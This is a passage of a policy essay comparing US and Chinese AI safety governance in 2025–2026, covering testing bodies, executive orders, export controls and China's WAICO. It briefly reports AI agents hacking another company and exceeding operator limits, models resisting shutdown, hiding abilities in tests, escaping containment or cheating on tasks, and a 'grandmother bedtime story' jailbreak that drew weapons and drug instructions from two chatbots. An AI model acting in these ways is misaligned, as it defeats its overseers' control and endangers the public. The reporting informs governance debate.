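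The administration is still open to some international coordination. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, said in June 2026 that the White House was highly skeptical of supranational bodies but was discussing responses to certain national security threats with allies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes this as a willingness to cooperate on particular problems. Washington also announced talks with Beijing on AI risks in September. American officials object most strongly to standing institutions with authority over AI, and much less to arrangements in which they choose the partners and the subject.

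### Testing at home

CAISI kept testing models during these changes. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their older agreements to match the administration's priorities. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

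Developers often give the center a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a normal version may refuse to help plan a cyberattack even if it is able to. Experts from elsewhere in the government can join the tests, some of which take place in classified facilities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that the center's core work, checking models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, had changed little since the renaming.

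That continuity is evidence against a complete American retreat, but the center is fragile. The administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it in April 2026 and removed him after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November the center had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The head of NIST was running it alongside NIST itself. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Congress has never permanently established it in law, so a future commerce secretary could close it without new legislation.

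The center has also stopped publishing its research, so foreign governments now learn less from American tests than they did before. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

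The center has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still produces some public guidance. On October 16, 2026, it joined NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the document's main definition, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of the harm in such an incident, unlike in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where the computer system is the target.

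The agencies published this guidance after OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases. The recommended practices include limiting what an agent can reach, building ways to shut it down quickly, and bringing in outside auditors. They address loss of control, which the administration treated as a distraction in its UN speeches. The guidance is public, so any government can adopt these practices.

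### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that gave the government a second route to access frontier models before release. The order was a response to a jump in the models' hacking abilities. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An early draft of the order would have made government review mandatory, and a later draft gave the government 90 days. The final version made review voluntary and cut the period to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

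The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out a voluntary process that starts with a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals, banks and utilities can strengthen their defenses early. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

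The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at helping someone make a biological weapon but unremarkable at hacking could fall outside the order. CAISI's agreements cover more kinds of risk. Yet *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and reduces NIST to a consulting role. It also finds no stated purpose for the 30 days of access beyond identifying covered models, and no explanation of how the process connects with CAISI's tests.

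Companies can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps, as could a narrow definition or a review too short to find the danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) instead criticizes having the NSA director both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments, since they have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money.

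The White House met with companies about the resulting framework in August but decided not to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision baffling. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, because a detailed test of hacking skills could help attackers. The reason for keeping the rules of the process secret is less clear, and the secrecy prevents other governments from copying them or judging whether American review is rigorous enough to rely on.

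The order has both advantages and disadvantages for safety compared with 2024. The Trump administration replaced Biden's compulsory reporting with a request. But the new process involves agencies with far more expertise in cyberattacks than the AI Safety Institute had, and they can see a covered model before anyone outside its developer's circle uses it. The process mainly benefits American networks.

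### The export controls on Anthropic's models

In the same month, the government went beyond voluntary requests and placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took both models off the market. It then worked with the company on stronger security before making them available again. The Congressional Research Service describes the measure as a requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It suggests that Congress examine how such action affects companies' willingness to cooperate with the voluntary order.

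This was a stronger intervention than any the Biden administration made against a frontier model, and a government that stops a product this way is hard to describe as indifferent to the dangers of AI. But it acted alone, on its own assessment of the danger, and gave foreign customers and the institutes' network no say.

The administration's wider dispute with Anthropic makes the episode harder to interpret. In March the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. A national security memorandum of June 5 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies they were in conflict with. There is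 no proof that officials did this with the export controls, and the models' hacking abilities were a serious concern in their own right. Even so, other developers have reason to question how voluntary the system is.

China can learn more from this episode than from most of the speeches. It showed that Washington can withdraw an American model worldwide at short notice, which would also deny it to any testing body led from Shanghai. The US has therefore kept much of its power to obstruct a successor to its leadership.

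### States, companies and the new Congress

States also regulate AI, and they kept passing laws while the administration and many Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York adopted a similar law that December. Texas and Utah have passed narrower laws on how companies use AI. In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws but did not do so, and Trump later told the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court.

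These laws bind frontier developers because many have their headquarters in California and all do business there. They also give foreign governments some information, since anyone can read a published safety framework. But a US state cannot negotiate common limits with China.

On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed a new voluntary agreement with Trump at the White House. It calls for safeguards on the models, internal teams to monitor them, independent outside assessors, and oversight by a board committee. According to ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name*, the agreement has no legal force, though its text leaves open the possibility that the measures could one day become law. Trump then formed a Super Intelligence Force under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. El Cronista's *What is Trump's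 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that nothing released so far gives this group a role in enforcing the agreement.

Some people in the industry want the government to go further. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked Washington to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. According to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported that call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build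 the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to keep out competitors.

Sacks's objection has some force, because the companies asking for expensive safeguards are the ones best able to afford them. But it does not explain why so many employees signed the letter. The executives' public support also removes one common argument against federal rules, that the industry would resist them, and it means American companies may be more willing than their government to take part in safety coordination abroad.

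The November 2026 elections may change federal law before they change diplomacy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate and will take control in January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI, to expand incident reporting and to require audits when companies use AI systems to build new models. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. Members of both parties have formed a House caucus on AI safety.

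The new Democratic majority cannot override a Trump veto alone. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when everyone votes, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Democrats also disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI, because existing committees want to keep their authority. Congress could still give CAISI more money and investigate why it stopped publishing. It has less control over whether American diplomats negotiate with other governments, because the president largely controls foreign policy.

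### The administration's case

Trump's officials deny that they have given up leadership, and say the US leads by building the best AI and getting other countries to use it. According to CSIS, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the administration wanted American AI to become the global benchmark and would help partners build their own AI systems on secure American infrastructure. Technical standards would then spread with the products, without a treaty or a new bureaucracy. The Action Plan also commits the US to countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, so the administration intends to compete with China in those bodies even as it rejects a larger role for them.

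There is a reasonable argument that the US has structural leadership in Young's sense. It holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against about 15 percent for China, according to figures Tanner and colleagues take from the UN's scientific panel on AI. A country with that share can affect how others use the technology without a UN resolution. Governments are also joining American initiatives. In June 2026, at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, 34 other nations signed a US statement in favor of a pro-growth approach to AI.

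Knight accepts much of this argument but thinks the administration is applying it badly. She agrees with Vance that strict foreign rules can hold back innovation, and she wants American models to spread so that censored Chinese ones do not become the default. But she argues that the US needs to be present in the bodies that write the rules, including the International Organization for Standardization and the AI institutes' network, because American companies can lose markets to regulations that American officials made no effort to influence.

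The administration's own decisions have weakened its case for leading by export. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings briefing on the summer's summits, argued in July that the embargo on Anthropic's models had damaged the government's hopes of exporting American AI. A foreign hospital or ministry that builds its services on an American model now knows that Washington may suspend access to it. The White House also keeps its testing framework secret, so other countries can't adopt it as they can the incident practices that NIST published in October.

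Even successful exports would not amount to safety coordination, because customers can buy American AI without agreeing to share incident reports or limit dangerous uses. The administration has a plausible strategy for setting technical rules and winning partners, but apart from its talks with China, it has not offered one for handling severe risks together with other countries that build frontier models.

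### Other democracies softened too

Other governments made similar changes. Kraus found that the G7's June 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", though the group had adopted a code of conduct on AI risks less than two years earlier. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, and said the institute would not study bias or freedom of speech. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the act's transparency rules took effect that August.

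Kraus considers the Trump administration a chief cause of this shift but not the only one. France provides the best evidence for other causes. In late 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, though it had proposed such rules itself eighteen months earlier. In between, ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment, and the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros. One of Mistral's founders, a former French minister, warned that the cost of compliance could kill the company.

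The timing suggests that some softening would have happened under any American president, which weakens the idea that Washington's withdrawal caused a general collapse of safety policy. The softening also makes the United States harder to replace, because governments that might have taken over some of its role were becoming less interested in doing so. The World Health Organization had the same problem in 2025.

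Much of the technical work continued despite the change in tone. Several institutes kept testing models together, and Canada and Britain signed a new agreement between their institutes. By September 2026, more than 20 governments, most of them European, were asking for binding safeguards on frontier models, but neither the US nor China had joined them.

### 2024 and late 2026 compared

In the table, "replaced" means that the US government now pursues a similar purpose by different, possibly weaker, means. "Kept" means only that something still exists.

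| Item | End of 2024 | Late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight of frontier developers | Compulsory reports under Biden's order | Voluntary access for up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409 | Replaced |
| Government testing body | US AI Safety Institute | CAISSI, with $10 million a year and no permanent leader | Kept |
| Agreements to test unreleased models | Anthropic and OpenAI | Those two plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Kept and extended |
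| Publication of the testing body's research | Some reports public | Stopped, apart from general guidance | Dropped |
| Membership of the institutes' network | Founding member | Still listed as a member when the network changed its name in December 2025 | Kept |
| Leadership of the institutes' network | First chair | Britain coordinates | Dropped |
| Support for joint safety texts at summits | Signed at Bletchley and Seoul | Refused to sign in Paris, rejected global governance in New Delhi | Dropped |
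| Initiative at the UN | Introduced the first major AI resolution | Working-level presence and opposition to global governance | Dropped |
| Membership of the two cyber bodies | Member of both | Left both | Dropped |
| Safety promises by companies | Voluntary commitments to Biden | Voluntary agreement with Trump | Replaced |
| Partnerships with friendly states | Mostly about safety and responsible use | Mostly about supply chains and exports, through Pax Silica | Replaced |
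| Talks with China on AI risk | One official meeting, in Geneva | New talks announced in September 2026 | Replaced |
| State AI laws | Several, including a broad one in Colorado | More, including frontier AI laws in California and New York | Kept and extended |

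## Whether China has the will and the standing to lead on AI safety

In mid-2025 commentators began to argue that China could take over leadership on AI safety. No single writer sets out the argument in full, but it usually comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States has stopped leading international work on AI safety.
2. Other governments still want somebody to coordinate that work.
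3. China offers to do it.
4. China takes the dangers of AI seriously.
5. Therefore, China can lead.

The boldest claim for Chinese leadership came from a late 2025 editorial in *Nature* titled "China is leading the world on AI governance". According to a critical response from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, the editorial argued that China's dedication to regulating AI made it well suited to lead and urged other governments to join WAICO. In July 2025, Wired had already reported from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that Chinese researchers were preparing a global AI agenda without American input. A year later, a public radio report carried by KEDM (2026) similarly contrasted Xi Jinping's offer to lead with a "fairly disengaged" Trump administration.

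Other writers make weaker claims. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, wrote that the change in American policy might create a leadership vacuum that China "could partially fill" by working with receptive partners. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects China's influence in international organizations to grow as Washington dismisses global governance, but thinks the organizations may lose influence. He argues that solving the hardest problems requires both countries, since they dominate the development and use of AI. If he is right, China could end up leading institutions that can do little about frontier AI, even if all four premises are true.

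The US retreat is only partial, since Washington gave up most of its safety diplomacy but kept testing models. China's standing depends heavily on its technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead would lack traction without Chinese models with a worldwide following. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, just before the Shanghai conference where China launched WAICO. By December 2026 its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best open-weight model and about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). No agreement on frontier AI can work without a country this close to the frontier, but other governments may still not trust China to run one.

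### The critics and their replies

Basu objects to the values China would bring. He expects Beijing to use international bodies to promote governance that puts state control above individual liberty, and he points out that a Chinese language model might censor political topics wherever people use it. He also sees little explicit support among developing countries for China's AI program, as with its cyber diplomacy.

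His essay appeared two months before WAICO gained its 29 founding members, so he may have underestimated the support. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a July 2026 collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China considers WAICO a more attractive offer than most. She says Xi is betting on countries that cannot afford frontier American models and dislike following rules they did not help write, but she wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced. Safety coordination may also need less agreement on values than other kinds of governance. For example, two governments that disagree about free speech can both want a warning when a model escapes its developer's control.

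Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, worry about what will happen if China succeeds. They say Chinese rules could spread through international standards bodies, regional agreements, and the digital infrastructure that Chinese companies build abroad. In 2025, Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organizations. Since 2017, Chinese companies have invested in or contracted for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries. A ministry that buys Chinese equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may adopt Chinese-style rules for convenience.

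One of those rules, a Chinese security requirement known as TC260-003, makes developers sample 4,000 items from any source of training data. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and negative" information, which includes political content the Communist Party dislikes, the developer has to reject the whole source. If other countries copied the rule, an American company would have to build a separate model for them, accept the censorship or leave those markets.

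This evidence is about setting rules and does little to show whether China can coordinate work on severe risks. Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk also acknowledge a debate about whether China's many proposals reflect technical skill or an effort to submit as many as possible. They recommend that the United States compete inside the international bodies, so they agree with the vacuum argument that American absence helps China. They differ from *Nature* mainly in thinking the result would be bad.

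Other critics hold that when Chinese officials talk about governance, they mean development. Alex Colville of the China Media Project traces this to the 2017 national AI plan, which presented higher international status as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. He also cites an expert commentary, published with a recent Chinese safety framework, that said the framework would help win international trust and prepare Chinese AI to expand abroad. He expects "China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflict. *From innovation to deployment* finds that China's promises of inclusive AI governance lack practical substance.

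In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu interprets the AI plans that Washington and Beijing published in July 2025 as bids for control and legitimacy. She warns that the two competing plans could leave a governance vacuum. In that case, no country would replace the US as leader.

Self-interest is compatible with leadership, however, and Keohane's account of cooperation assumes that states act on it. A government that wants foreigners to buy its AI has a reason to make it safe, and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that this incentive grows as Chinese models approach the frontier. The incentive is weakest where safety would slow development or reduce sales, so China's choices in those cases are the best evidence of how seriously it takes safety.

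### What Chinese leaders say about severe risks

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is the most favorable collection of evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, compiled it to show that China would negotiate, so it leaves out contrary evidence. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition among countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for constant improvement in measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems.

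Specialists disagree about how much to read into Xi's remark. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that it was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. But "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Lu saw a modest shift, since safety had usually come near the bottom of leaders' speeches and now had a prominent place.

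Other evidence suggests the government is still undecided. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview from May 2026, describes leaders who had moved safety much higher on their agenda but had not settled their views on it. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety and follows Chinese policy closely, writes in *AI Safety in China #24* that a report by a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control from human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

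Some leading Chinese scientists are much more worried. *Towards China-initiated actions on AI safety and governance* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warned that many AI companies were racing toward superintelligence without seriously considering how to prevent the dangers. Several of China's best-known AI researchers have signed international statements about the risk of extinction. They advise the government and their concern appears genuine, but they do not decide what Chinese companies may build.

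### The China AI Safety and Development Association

These scientists helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They found that a small group of scientists began raising concerns about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. Taking part in the 2023 Bletchley summit gave their concerns more legitimacy at home, and the new British and American institutes gave them a model to adapt.

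In June 2024 several Chinese panelists at a conference in Beijing welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute. A month later the Communist Party's leadership included an AI safety supervision system among its goals for the next five years, without specifying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the official institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one.

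CnAISDA's founders avoided choosing a winner by making it a network of existing institutions. They launched it in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, and its other members include:

- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research center
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also backed by the state
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry
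- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under that ministry, which mostly supports industry and had done little international work on AI.

The network's leading figures include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, introduced the network to foreign readers in a newspaper article, though its website does not mention her. "Safety" comes before "development" in the network's English name but after it in the Chinese name. Singer and colleagues suggest that the difference may be meant to emphasize safety abroad and development at home.

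In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA did not test models itself, and its founders designed it mainly to represent China abroad without placing new duties on Chinese developers. Fu said the government supported it, but outsiders could not tell which ministry did. A foreign institute that reached an understanding with CnAISDA would therefore not know who in Beijing, if anyone, would carry it out.

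The American center is also small, but it has agreements to examine unreleased models, and CnAISDA has no known equivalent agreements. CnAISDA's defenders can reply that Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks, and that CAICT and the laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai have staff who test models. CnAISDA's founding document also addresses catastrophic and existential risks, which other new institutes were paying less attention to at the time. CnAISDA gives foreign scientists a counterpart to approach, though it cannot make commitments for the Chinese state.

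### Frameworks and binding rules

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is guidance, so it doesn't require companies to act on the dangers it describes. The second version, from September 2025, warns that open-source models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It recommends stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the admission that the risk existed but called the remedy unsatisfying.

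The third version came a year later and went much further. According to MIRI, it describes AI development as increasingly self-accelerating and raises the possibility that this could exceed human control. It identifies deception and disobedience by AI systems as risks, and covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of containment. These are among the main worries of Western safety researchers, so the drafters have plainly followed their work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety, which may turn such concerns into technical standards.

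China's binding AI rules deal mostly with matters other than safety. Singer and colleagues describe regulations on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The 2023 regulation requires security assessments, but mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of a model's answers. It also requires companies that offer a model to the public to reflect "core socialist values" and to register their algorithms first. A later amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the article created no new duties for developers.

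Chinese officials can legally block a model before release, which American officials mostly cannot do. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that models must pass government safety and content reviews, though the rules do not cover changes a company makes afterward. Beijing could add tests for biological weapons or loss of control to these reviews without creating a new system, and it may be moving toward doing so. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the national AI regulator had flagged both kinds of risk, and in October it reported that experts had drafted proposals for a general AI law. China regulates AI strictly, but it will have few binding requirements on the most severe dangers until such proposals become law.

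### What Chinese companies promise and do

Chinese AI companies have made promises similar to those of their Western competitors. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. CAICT announced the text, and an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry organized the signing, so these nominally private promises had the ministry's backing. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at the time.

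| Promise | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for severe threats by attacking one's own models | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose what models can do and where they fall short | Yes | Yes |
| Create teams or structures responsible for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Set red lines and decide what to do if a model crosses them | Yes | No |
| Take safety measures for open-source releases | No specific promise | Yes |

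The missing red lines matter most, because without them a company can find that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. Scott Singer suggests that the authorities may have thought red lines too restrictive while they were trying to revive the economy. An industry pledge can still lead to law in China. An earlier pledge from the same alliance formed the basis for rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

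In July 2025 companies renewed the commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was uneven elsewhere too. That November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared company policies with the EU's code of practice for AI. It cited risk frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) or Alibaba.

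State-backed institutions have published more than these developers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results. CAICT found that most of the coding models it evaluated had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In February 2026 it added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, and it invites companies to register for tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Chinese institutions therefore have some ability to test for severe risks. But companies register by invitation, and even a good public benchmark cannot show what a company found in a model before releasing it.

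In late 2025, China Media Project staff tested chatbots by asking for dangerous information as if it were a grandmother's bedtime story, a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt. The tests were informal and covered only a few products, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released newer models, so the results reveal little about safeguards in late 2026. But they show that heavy regulation had not produced basic protection against misuse by late 2025.

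More recent reports are more encouraging. By October 2026, Concordia AI had reported that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had set up a safety department, and that DeepSeek was working to stop AI agents from cheating on their tasks. Some of the remaining weakness may come from a lack of chips. Una Hajdari cites industry observers who say that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have focused on capability instead. If so, American chip controls may be making Chinese models less safe as well as less capable. However, in monitoring that is not limited to Chinese models, Concordia AI found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and by August its risk indices had risen severalfold.

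Moonshot made the clearest sacrifice of capability for safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one still gained 48 points, about a sixth less than it would have gained without the removal.

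That is a real sacrifice for a company competing on capability, and no known Chinese law required it. But the safer version was far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot made the model's weights public on November 4, so anyone can train it further and possibly restore some of what the company removed. A company can also withdraw a voluntary measure like this if a competitor doesn't match it.

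### Limits on foreign access

Open-weight models put the government's stated concern about safety in conflict with its commercial strategy. They have won Chinese companies users around the world, and Xi praised them again in Shanghai. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* cites people involved who said that in July 2026, commerce ministry officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu limiting foreign downloads of weights. The ministry would still have let foreigners use the models as an online service.

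On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban the export of AI with strong abilities to carry out cyberattacks, escape from isolated test environments or copy itself. Exporters would need a license for other frontier models that had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The proposal allowed a month for comments, but companies had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies at once.

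The commerce ministry justified its plan to curb AI exports by citing the risk that hostile groups could use the technology against critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The proposed ban on exporting AI that can copy itself or escape is the closest China has come to a binding red line for frontier AI. But it would not stop a Chinese company from building such a system or using it in China, and it would not cover technology already in the public domain.

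The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that China's AI export controls serve more to give it leverage than to improve safety. The thresholds would cover almost any Chinese frontier model, dangerous or not, and the list includes chip designs that carry no risk of misuse. Foreigners could still use Chinese models as a service, which would leave them dependent on a Chinese provider. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that Beijing has recently used the same export list mainly for technologies other countries depend on, such as rare earth processing.

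Beijing probably has both motives, and the draft's treatment of open-weight models suggests that it has not yet chosen between them. Exports involving open-source AI would get quick approval through "automatic licensing", so most releases could continue for now. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* says Beijing may eventually apply stricter rules to riskier models. Such rules would make the claim that China takes safety seriously more credible. They would also give Beijing a power like the one Washington used when it suspended Anthropic's models. Governments that chose Chinese AI because nobody could take it away would then have to reconsider that risk.

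## The World AI Cooperation Organization that China founded

China took its largest step toward leading international AI governance when it founded WAICO in July 2026. By November, 38 states had signed the founding agreement. The organization's aims include safe AI, but China has so far mostly offered training, technology and help with using AI. Governments have said little in public about how WAICO will make decisions or who will pay for it.

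### From a declaration to a treaty

China began the project before the American retreat. Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short declaration of principles, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and fifteen months before Trump returned to office. In it, China asserted that all states have an equal right to develop and use AI, opposed exclusive groups, and supported talks within the United Nations on creating an international institution to govern AI.

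Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. Li also announced a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Guey and colleagues list its principles as benefit to the people, respect for sovereignty, a focus on development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. One point deals directly with safety and calls for risk assessments, testing and shared information about threats. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

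Xi himself took up the proposal on November 1, 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Vedomosti's *Россия и Китай подписали соглашение о создании организации в области ИИ* (2026), he said the new body could develop international rules, promote cooperation between countries and make AI a "public good" for the international community. He used the term more loosely than economists, who reserve it for goods that no one can be kept from using. An organization can limit its services to its members.

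For almost a year after Li's speech, no government formally announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. In June 2026 China was still "stepping up preparations", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On July 16, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement in Shanghai. Xi announced the organization the next day at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 declaration, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. China nevertheless founded it as an independent body outside the UN.

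Eight more states signed at the end of July. The total had reached 38 by November 9, and China's foreign ministry counted all of them as founding members.

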